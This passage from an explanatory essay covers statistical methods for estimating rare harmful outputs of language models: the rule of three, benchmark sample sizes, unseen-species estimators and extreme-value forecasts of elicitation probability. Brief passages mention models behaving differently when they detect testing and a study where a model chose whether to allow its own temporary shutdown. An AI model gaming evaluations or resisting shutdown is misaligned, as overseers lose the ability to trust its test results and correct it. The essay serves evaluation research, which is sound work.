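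Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after it, so a ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged. For the household chatbot, with 1,000 answers and a risk per answer of either one in ten million or half that, the ratio is 0.99995.

An evaluator can also start from a desired ratio $\tau$ and ask whether a test of at most $N_{\max}$ prompts could reach it. It can do so only if the elevated rate is above

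$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With $r$ and $\tau$ both at a half, $p_{\min}$ is then about 1.4 in 100,000, and below that rate even a clean result on all 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of elevated risk. A company with an automated judge might be able to run many more prompts, though, and ten times as many would lower $p_{\min}$ tenfold. Some estimators also need far fewer samples than plain repetition.

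$\tau$ should depend on what is at stake. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, $\tau$ is 0.01. The regulator then needs 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur then compares a clean result with a single observed failure. The table shows how much each result multiplies the odds of elevated risk, calculated from the preprint's figures for 520 prompts with $r = 1/2$.

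| Elevated rate | Clean result | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 1.00 | 1.99 |

A clean result and a single harmful output carry equal evidence when the elevated rate is about $\ln(1/r) / (2n(1-r))$, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Below this rate, the harmful output is stronger evidence. Kaur emphasises that the clean result is stronger above it, carrying 1.4 times as much evidence at a rate of 1%, for example.

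In that example, the single harmful output also favours the safer hypothesis when the elevated rate is 1%, because about five would be expected at that rate. Kaur acknowledges that this reverses below 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. So the elevated rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it.

### Eight test suites

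Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used suites, including AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (400), StrongREJECT (313), XSTest (250) and a version of SafetyBench (2,100). Kaur used the number of prompts in each suite and an assumed harm rate to work out what a result could establish, without running any models.

The suites detect common harms reasonably well. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the harm rate is 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, which is more than any of the suites has. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time.

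Comparing how often two models produce an output takes more prompts than ruling out a given rate for one model. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. The suites had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that drop.

The suites don't all measure the same thing, as Kaur admits. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit is therefore best read as a statement about sample sizes. It supports one modest recommendation, that a laboratory with no failures in 520 prompts should report an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, and not just that it saw no harmful outputs.

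Skilled testers can get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a team that hunts for dangerous answers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's arithmetic, one failed hunt is then as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts, if the elevated rate is 0.1%. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed hunts together are weaker evidence than that one. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the 90%, a team would have to practise on a model known to misbehave. A hunt counts as one trial however many prompts it involves, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

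### Where the odds start

A likelihood ratio multiplies the starting odds, so the conclusion depends on those odds too. Bayesian statisticians make them explicit with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test.

If the company starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), then after 1,000 clean answers there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. This agrees with the rule of three, although the rule's 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not how probable any particular rate is. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, gives 0.19%. The expected number of dangerous answers in a billion is about a million under the uniform prior and half a million under the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly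 neutral priors can conflict in this way when no events have occurred, and recommends using any real information available.

Even when a prior is based on real information, the conclusion can come almost entirely from the prior rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing and must have an even chance of running for a million. They ask what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude that the program meets this requirement. With one prior that is just strong enough, the observer already gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%.

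Assume a flat prior on the failure rate. After a period of length $t_0$ with no failures, the probability that a further period of length $t$ will also have none is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, which is one half when the two periods are equally long. By the same formula, a chatbot that has given 1,000 answers without a failure has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving the next billion without one.

Confidence in ordinary software can also come from evidence that a program has no faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish this from evidence that a failure rate is low. Careful design and proof can make it more probable that a program has no faults, and such a program won't fail however long it runs. Such evidence doesn't help with a chatbot that samples from its whole vocabulary, because the dangerous advice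 always has some probability.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Regulators of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. Some equipment had to have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that seeing one failure would take, on average, about 1.14 million years of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish such reliability.

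A chatbot is much easier to test than a flight computer, because the company can run thousands of copies and doesn't have to wait for events to happen in real time. Littlewood and Strigini noticed that, for software generally, very long tests became feasible as computers became faster, and doubts about whether the test could recognise a failure became more important. To bring its limit down to one in a billion, the company would need 3 billion clean answers. If its automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have to recheck 300,000 of them.

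Butler and Finelli also rejected estimating a program's reliability by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. For one program they examined, this would have meant removing 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. A company that retrains its chatbot after a bad answer has a similar problem, because its earlier samples came from a different model.

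The other shortcut is to add a second safeguard and multiply the failure rates. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers and a filter misses one such answer in 1,000, the combined rate is one in ten million, provided the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A filter may likewise fail on the same wordings that lead the chatbot to give dangerous advice, and checking that it doesn't would take as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly.

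### What the limit assumes

Even with independent answers, the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Kaur argues that if a model misbehaves only on prompts that are common in use but almost never come up in the test, the test will be clean even though users are not safe. Without some assumption linking the two sets of prompts, a clean test places no limit on the rate of misbehavior in use.

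Kaur also found that prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench had an average similarity of 0.18 on a standard measure of shared wording, compared with 0.057 between those prompts and 9,089 queries from real users. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent deliberate attacks. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't correct for that.

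The limit depends just as much on the judge. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the company's judge catches only 60% of dangerous answers, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $5/n$. If the judge can't read Welsh, the test gives no limit on the rate of dangerous advice in Welsh.

Finally, the limit is on a rate, and because $3/n$ is above zero however large $n$ is, it can't establish that the chatbot could not give the advice. Kaur argues that a harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of it, whereas finding no such output is almost as likely with a model that produces it very rarely as with one that can't produce it at all.

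The limit can still support a claim about what a user could get in a given number of attempts, though a weaker one than the company might expect. At the limiting rate, 1,000 answers have a 5% chance of all being harmless, so a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting the dangerous advice. A test of 1,000 harmless answers can't rule out that rate. To show with the same confidence that this user's chance is below 1%, the company would need about 300,000 answers, all harmless.

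## How much variety in a model's outputs has a sample missed?

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that the testers named in advance, but it doesn't help with bad advice that nobody thought to look for. To assess that risk, the company would want to know how much of what the chatbot can say about a mouldy bathroom is missing from its 1,000 answers.

Suppose the testers sort the answers into kinds by the products and steps they recommend. A few kinds, such as scrubbing with diluted bleach, appear dozens of times each, but 60 kinds appear exactly twice and 250 appear only once. With so many kinds seen only once, the testers have probably missed others.

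Statisticians call this the *unseen-species problem* because its best-known case concerns butterflies. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reprints the story from a Stanford brochure. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked how many words Shakespeare knew, treating his works as the sample and the words he knew but never wrote as the unseen species.

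For a language model, each output corresponds to a catch and each kind of output to a species. The methods assume that the outputs are independent samples from the same distribution.

### The probability of a new kind

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds absent from a sample. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which according to Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, goes back to their codebreaking in the Second World War. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ outputs, the estimate is

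$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

For the chatbot, this is 250/1,000, so the next answer has about a 25% chance of being a kind the testers haven't seen.

This works because each answer can be treated as a fresh one and checked against the other 999. Exactly 250 of the answers are of a kind that doesn't appear among the others, so a fresh answer should be of a new kind about a quarter of the time.

A kind with probability $p_x$ is absent from $n$ outputs with probability $(1-p_x)^n$, so the expected missing mass is $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n$. The expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, which is the expected missing mass of a sample with one fewer output, so the estimate is very slightly too high on average. A bound reported in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) limits the excess here to at most 0.2 percentage points.

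Chance matters more. If $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n} + \frac{f_1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right]$$

If 250 distinct outputs appear once and 60 appear twice in a sample of 1,000, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing probability has a typical error of about 1.8 percentage points. Skorski proves that the mean squared error is at most about $0.61/n$ for a sample of $n$ outputs, so the typical error for 1,000 outputs is at most about 2.5 points.

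The company can estimate this without knowing how many kinds exist. Lee and Böhme show that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many kinds a sample is expected to contain once, twice, three times and so on. The remainder is $\sum_x p_x^{n+1}$, where $p_x$ is the probability of kind $x$ and $n$ is the number of answers sampled. The most common kind dominates this sum. If it makes up half of all answers, the remainder for 1,000 answers is below $10^{-300}$. Lee and Böhme also wrote a program that searches for a better formula for a given sample. Its formulas had about 80% of the squared error of Good and Turing's, so the typical error fell by about a tenth.

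The same arithmetic applies to the text a model learns from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training to reduce such errors.

The 25% includes every kind of answer that the testers haven't seen, whether useful, dangerous or gibberish. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) make a similar point in *NOVA* about systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on the successes. The Good-Turing estimate measures the variety within one batch, so it can be high even if the batch is full of novel but invalid results. Researchers using these systems want the probability of *valid* results that no earlier batch contained, which may be much smaller.

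### The number of missing kinds

The company might also want to know how many kinds make up the missing 25%. There must be quite a few, since a kind with a probability of several per cent would almost certainly have appeared in 1,000 answers. The statistician Anne Chao turned this thought into a lower bound in 1984:

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $f_0$ is the number of unseen kinds. For the chatbot this gives $250^2/(2 \times 60)$, or about 521.

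The derivation takes only a few lines. Write $\lambda_x = np_x$ for the number of times kind $x$ is expected to appear. To a good approximation, it appears exactly $i$ times with probability $e^{-\lambda_x}\lambda_x^i/i!$. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected counts:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0] = \sum_x e^{-\lambda_x}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_x \lambda_x e^{-\lambda_x}, \qquad 2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2] = \sum_x \lambda_x^2 e^{-\lambda_x}$$

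The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives $\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[f_0] \times 2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]$. Dividing by $2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]$ and substituting the observed counts for $\mathbb{E}[f_1]$ and $\mathbb{E}[f_2]$ gives Chao's bound.

The two sides are equal only when every kind is equally probable. Each of the 521 unseen kinds would then have a probability of 0.048%, and together they would make up the missing 25%. If the probabilities are unequal, more than 521 kinds are unseen.

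The figure is itself an estimate, because another 1,000 answers would have slightly different counts. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a corrected version, $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, which gives 510 for the chatbot. They were looking for short pieces of text that improve a model's performance when added to a prompt, and used the bound to estimate how many their search had missed. They note that the bound covers only pieces their search methods could eventually have found, so it excludes useful text those methods would never produce.

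There is no corresponding upper bound. Suppose one ten-thousandth of the chatbot's probability is divided among a billion kinds of bizarre advice. There is a 90% chance that none of them appears in 1,000 answers, so the testers' counts would usually look the same whether or not those kinds exist. Orlitsky and colleagues conclude that estimating the total number of kinds is impossible without further assumptions.

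The usual extra assumption is that every kind has a probability of at least $1/k$ for some known $k$. Estimating the total number of kinds to within a small fraction of $k$ then takes on the order of $k/\log k$ samples, which is a little less than $k$. This assumption is reasonable for an urn that holds a known number of balls, but it is hard to justify for a chatbot that samples from its whole vocabulary, because some texts have probabilities far below one in $10^{1000}$.

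The missing mass doesn't have this problem, because a billion kinds with a combined probability of one in 10,000 add only 0.01 percentage points to it, even though they could add a billion to the number of unseen kinds.

### How far ahead can a forecast reach?

Corbet didn't ask how many species lived in Malaya. He asked how many new ones he would catch in two more years, which is easier, because species too rare to be caught don't affect the answer. In 1956 Good and George Toulmin gave a formula for it. If the new sample is $t$ times as large as the old one, the expected number of new kinds is approximately

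$$U = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - t^4 f_4 + \dots$$

For Corbet, $t$ was 1, and the sum $118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots$ came to 75 new species.

The alternating signs come from a power series. A kind is new if it is absent from the old sample and present in the new one, which has probability $e^{-\lambda_x}(1 - e^{-t\lambda_x})$. The bracket expands to $t\lambda_x - (t\lambda_x)^2/2 + \dots$. Multiplying each term by $e^{-\lambda_x}$ and summing over all kinds gives the expected counts from Chao's argument, times powers of $t$.

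If the testers read another 100 answers, $t$ is 0.1, and they should expect $25 - 0.6$, or about 24 new kinds. If they read another 1,000, $t$ is 1, and they should expect $250 - 60$, or 190, adjusted by the counts of kinds seen three or more times. For $t$ up to 1, Orlitsky and colleagues give the typical error as at most about $t\sqrt{n}$, ignoring a constant factor, which is about 32 kinds when $t$ is 1.

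The formula becomes unreliable beyond a doubling of the sample. With $t = 2$, the weights on the counts are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, reaching 32,768 at the fifteenth term. When the formula is applied to Corbet's table to forecast four more years of trapping, the running total is −188,220 species after 14 terms and 8,388 after 15. The formula is still right on average, but one species more or less in a late column changes the forecast by thousands.

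Efron and Thisted's remedy was to shrink the later weights. Orlitsky and colleagues show that this amounts to cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the cuts. A single cut leaves a large error, but the error changes sign from one cut to the next, so averaging removes most of it. They measure a forecast's squared error as a share of $(nt)^2$, where $nt$ is the most new kinds that could appear. For their smoothed formulas, this share is at most about $n^{-1/t}$, whatever the output distribution.

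Requiring the relative squared error to stay below some level $\delta$ gives

$$t \le \frac{\ln n}{\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Again leaving aside constants, if the company accepts a $\delta$ of 1%, a sample of 1,000 supports a forecast for about 1.5 times as many further answers, and a sample of a million only doubles that multiple, to about 3. Orlitsky and colleagues also prove that no formula that works for every distribution can do better than this by more than a constant factor, so the largest multiple such a formula can reach is proportional to $\log n$.

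An example may help to explain why. Imagine two chatbots. The even one has 842 rare kinds of answer, each with a probability of 0.048%. The long-tailed one has 326 rare kinds with a probability of 0.1% each, and a further 13% of its probability is spread over so many kinds that none is likely to appear twice. Common kinds make up the rest of the answers in both. In 1,000 answers, the rare kinds of either chatbot would give about 250 seen once and 60 seen twice, and both chatbots have a missing mass of 25%. These are the new kinds to expect in further answers:

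| Further answers | Even chatbot | Long-tailed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 206 |
| 9,000 | 514 | 1,290 |
| 100,000 | 521 | 13,120 |

Up to a doubling of the sample, it hardly matters which chatbot the company has, but at 100,000 further answers the difference is 25-fold. The main sign of this in the original sample is the number of rare kinds seen three times, which would be about 10 for the even chatbot and about 20 for the long-tailed one. The common kinds could easily hide that difference. A long forecast means inferring a large future difference from small, noisy differences in the counts, and the noise grows with every power of $t$.

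*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) gives the best possible rate more exactly for a fixed multiple $t$ above 1. The relative squared error shrinks as $n^{-2/(t+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The company would therefore need about a thousand times as many answers to halve the typical error of a forecast with $t = 9$, and about $10^{30}$ times as many with $t = 100$.

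These limits concern the worst case, and a company can forecast further if it assumes how the rare kinds are distributed. For example, it might assume Zipf's law, in which the probability of the $k$-th most common kind is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. Avestimehr and colleagues derive a scaling law under which finding ten times as many kinds then takes about $10^\alpha$ times as many outputs, or 100 times as many if $\alpha$ is 2. But the sample can provide evidence for the pattern only among kinds common enough to appear in it.

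Forecasts far beyond the sample have also been wrong in practice for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, generated a billion tokens from each of several models and counted the distinct 50-token strings that matched the training text word for word. For GPT-Neo 6B they found 591,475. They extrapolated by repeatedly simulating the next find with the Good-Turing estimate and updating the counts, which gave a total of about 3.6 million. When they generated 500 times as much output, they found more than 30 million.

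They had described the 3.6 million as a lower bound, so the result didn't contradict it, but as a forecast it was poor, nearly ten times too low. The early results were also a poor guide to which model had memorised more. Pythia 1.4B produced more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B at first, but fell behind as sampling continued.

### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to knowledge in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They argue that a model may know many things that a test happens to miss, and that an evaluation should estimate these too. In their main experiment, they asked nine models then in common use to list 20 mathematical theorems, including rare ones, and repeated the request 30,000 times at a temperature of 1. They also asked each model 3,000 times for 50 human diseases.

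Their method, KnowSum, first discards any name that it can't find in a reference source (Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki for theorems, and the Disease Ontology for diseases). It then merges names that lead to the same entry, counts how often each entry appears, and applies Efron and Thisted's smoothed formula to the counts. Li and colleagues set $t$ to 100, so each estimated total is the number of entries they would expect to have seen after 100 times as many further requests. The results below are for names that include the word "theorem" and for all human diseases.

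| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
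| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

In the top two rows, ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the larger estimated total because more of its theorems were rare in its answers. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible, since ChatGPT-4o was trained on more text. They also conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge, although seven of the nine models had already listed more than half of their estimated total of theorems.

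Two further experiments gave lower shares. In one, the models searched for medical papers and answered 340 biomedical questions, and KnowSum counted the subject keywords attached to the papers involved. The keywords observed were roughly a quarter of the models' estimated total in the search task and an eighth in the question task. In the other, Li and colleagues asked each model for a use of language models and for a job that a language model might dream of, 1,000 times each. Most models' answers covered about 23% of their estimated variety.

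To check the method, Li and colleagues shuffled the theorem answers 100 times. Each time, they hid part of the answers and forecast how many new theorems the hidden part contained. They did this with half, two thirds and three quarters of the answers hidden, which made the hidden part 1, 2 and 3 times as large as the visible part. The forecasts closely matched the actual counts.

That is good evidence for forecasts of up to 3 times the sample, but the totals in the table are forecasts for 100 times the sample. The natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of theorem names requested, is only about 13. For a sample of that size and a $t$ of 100, the error bound that Orlitsky and colleagues prove for this type of formula is about 0.83, ignoring constants. That is a weaker guarantee than always guessing half the maximum, which has an error of at most 0.25.

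Li and colleagues justify the choice of 100 by observing that the estimates level off at about 80. Unfortunately, the formula would make them level off in any case. It uses only the first $k$ counts, with $k$ set to 6, 8 or 10 in the main experiment, and its weight on kinds seen once is

$$t\left[1 - \left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^k\right]$$

With $k = 8$, this weight is 7.57 at $t = 80$ and 7.65 at $t = 100$, and it never exceeds 8. The other weights level off too. Suppose a model gave 1,000 different answers and would never repeat one. The next 100,000 answers would contain 100,000 new kinds, but the formula's forecast would be about 7,650.

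Something like this may have happened on the biomedical questions. For Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues saw 630 keywords and estimated a total of 6,596. With $k = 10$, the formula gives almost exactly that total if every keyword appeared only once. In that case, the counts would give no sign that new keywords were running out, and the total would come from the choice of $k$.

Some of the estimated totals are also inconsistent with each other. Li and colleagues repeated the theorem count with a wider category that also includes lemmas, laws, formulas and the like. DeepSeek-V3's estimated total fell from 241 to 203, and Gemini's from 515 to 478, although every theorem belongs to the wider category. Mistral-7B's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 for diseases of all types.

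The totals may not measure knowledge. LLaMA-V3-3B, with only 3 billion parameters, has higher totals than ChatGPT-4o for both theorems and diseases. It seems more likely that its lists vary more than that it knows more mathematics and medicine. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all raised the totals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it. A model might well recognise a theorem that it would never list. The totals are best read as rough estimates of how many verifiable names a model would eventually list, given one prompt and one set of decoding settings.

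### When do two outputs count as the same?

Every figure so far depends on how someone sorted outputs into kinds, and an evaluator's choice of kinds can determine the whole result. Quine's grammarian must similarly decide which utterances count as the same sequence, a problem Quine called one of "thickness".

The same 1,000 transcripts can give very different estimates of the missing mass, depending on which answers the company counts as the same. If answers must match word for word, all 1,000 might be different, which would give an estimate of 100%. If the company instead sorts them into "recommends bleach and ammonia" and "doesn't", all 1,000 belong to the second kind. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, though the rule of three shows that the true figure could still be as high as 0.3%.

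Merging kinds can lower the true missing mass but never raise it, because a merged kind is unseen only if all its parts are. Changing how kinds are defined can also greatly change their number. When Li and colleagues widened their category beyond theorems, ChatGPT-4o's estimated total rose from 1,189 to 2,410. The strings that Nasr and colleagues counted overlap, so a memorised passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them. Their 30 million strings therefore represent far fewer than 30 million passages.

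Named theorems are easy to count because different names for the same one, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras", can be matched using a reference work. For the dream jobs, Li and colleagues had to use a program that turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. They counted two answers as the same if their lists were closer than a chosen threshold. When they changed the threshold, the share of the estimated variety that had appeared in the sample stayed between 20% and 25% for most models. But a stable share doesn't show that the threshold separates jobs as a person would, and Li and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to automatically sort outputs such as proof techniques.

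The company should therefore choose its kinds to suit the claim it wants to make, preferably before it reads the answers. It needs different kinds for forecasting the variety of cleaning tips than for finding dangers. If its testers file every answer that recommends bleach under "bleach", an answer that recommends bleach with ammonia belongs to a kind they have already seen dozens of times, so the missing mass would not include it.

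## How can the probability of outputs too rare to sample be estimated?

The rule of three uses only the judge's verdict on each answer, and in a clean test all the verdicts are the same. Token probabilities are more informative because they show how likely each prompt was to produce the dangerous advice. An evaluator can measure the elicitation probability for many prompts and extrapolate to prompts that nobody has tried. They can also change the sampling so that the advice appears often, then correct the estimate for the change.

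### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) took the first route. Suppose the company collects 1,000 wordings of the cleaning question and works out the elicitation probability of the advice for each. Most of these probabilities are negligible, but a few are far higher, and wordings with such high probabilities will cause much of the harm in use. The highest probability among a million wordings is likely to be higher than any among the 1,000, and the company wants to know how much higher.

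Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. The highest of the 1,000 values estimates $p_{1{,}000}$, and the tenth highest estimates $p_{100}$. The test gives no direct estimate of $p_{1{,}000{,}000}$.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score always increases with probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half has a score of 0.37, one in 100 has −1.53, and one in ten million has −2.78.

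They then turn to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main theorems is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the values themselves look like. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called the Gumbel distribution. The share of prompts that score above a high value $\psi$ is then approximately

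$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants. The approximation holds because $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. By definition, a share $1/n$ of prompts score above $\psi_n$, the score of $p_n$. Setting $S(\psi_n) = 1/n$ and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\psi_n = \mu + \beta \log n$$

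Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, extend it to a larger $n$, and convert the result back into a probability with $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

Suppose that one in 100 of the company's wordings has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-10}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-8}$. The score then rises by 0.223 for every tenfold increase in the number of wordings:

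| Wordings | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.14 | $10^{-10}$ |
| 1,000 | −2.91 | $10^{-8}$ |
| 10,000 | −2.69 | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1 million | −2.24 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1 billion | −1.57 | $8 \times 10^{-3}$ |

In this example, each tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 0.8, so −10 becomes −8, then −6.4. With a multiplier of 0.75, the forecast for a million wordings would be about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, while with 0.85 it would be about $10^{-5}$, some 35 times lower. A small error in the slope can therefore change the forecast substantially.

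Even a perfect line wouldn't predict exactly how bad the worst wording will be. The chance that at least one of $n$ random prompts reaches $p_n$ is $1-(1-1/n)^n$, or about 63% when $n$ is large, so the worst of a million wordings will sometimes fall short of the forecast and sometimes exceed it.

The line also yields forecasts of two other quantities. One is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The other is the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

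$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel tail partly by analogy. Researchers have found that a model's average error on new text falls in a regular way as training continues. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more prompts is like training for longer, since both are a kind of search, and that the highest elicitation probability might rise just as regularly. This makes the straight line plausible, but whether real prompts follow it has to be tested.

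### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers discarded any that contained a key word from the answer. They divided the remaining prompts into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated real use. They used a small set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in each large set. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each.

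To limit computation, most of the tests used the probability of one fixed sentence that reveals the information, or of one key word in that sentence. The comparison method, a *log-normal* baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
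| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50 and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

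The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate falsely reassures a company. The log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they usually erred on the side of caution. Enlarging the evaluation set from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the straight-line method's average error by 0.68, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

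The probability that a model outputs one specific sentence is a poor substitute for the probability that it gives dangerous advice in any wording. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word anywhere. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

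They also tried 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then chose between two actions, such as making or not making a change that would temporarily shut it down. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. But a company mainly needs a forecast when nothing in its own test has gone wrong. When no system prompt in the evaluation set had led the model to prefer the bad action, the advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline.

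Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the evaluation set, and the set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The forecasts have no error bars. Both sets of prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts in response to the model. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones. They expect the line to extend further, but a forecast from 1,000 wordings to a billion would cover a factor of a million, well beyond anything they tested.

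### Making a rare output common

The second method is *importance sampling*. The evaluator samples from a different distribution, called the *proposal*, in which the behaviour is more common, and then weights each output to correct for the change in distribution.

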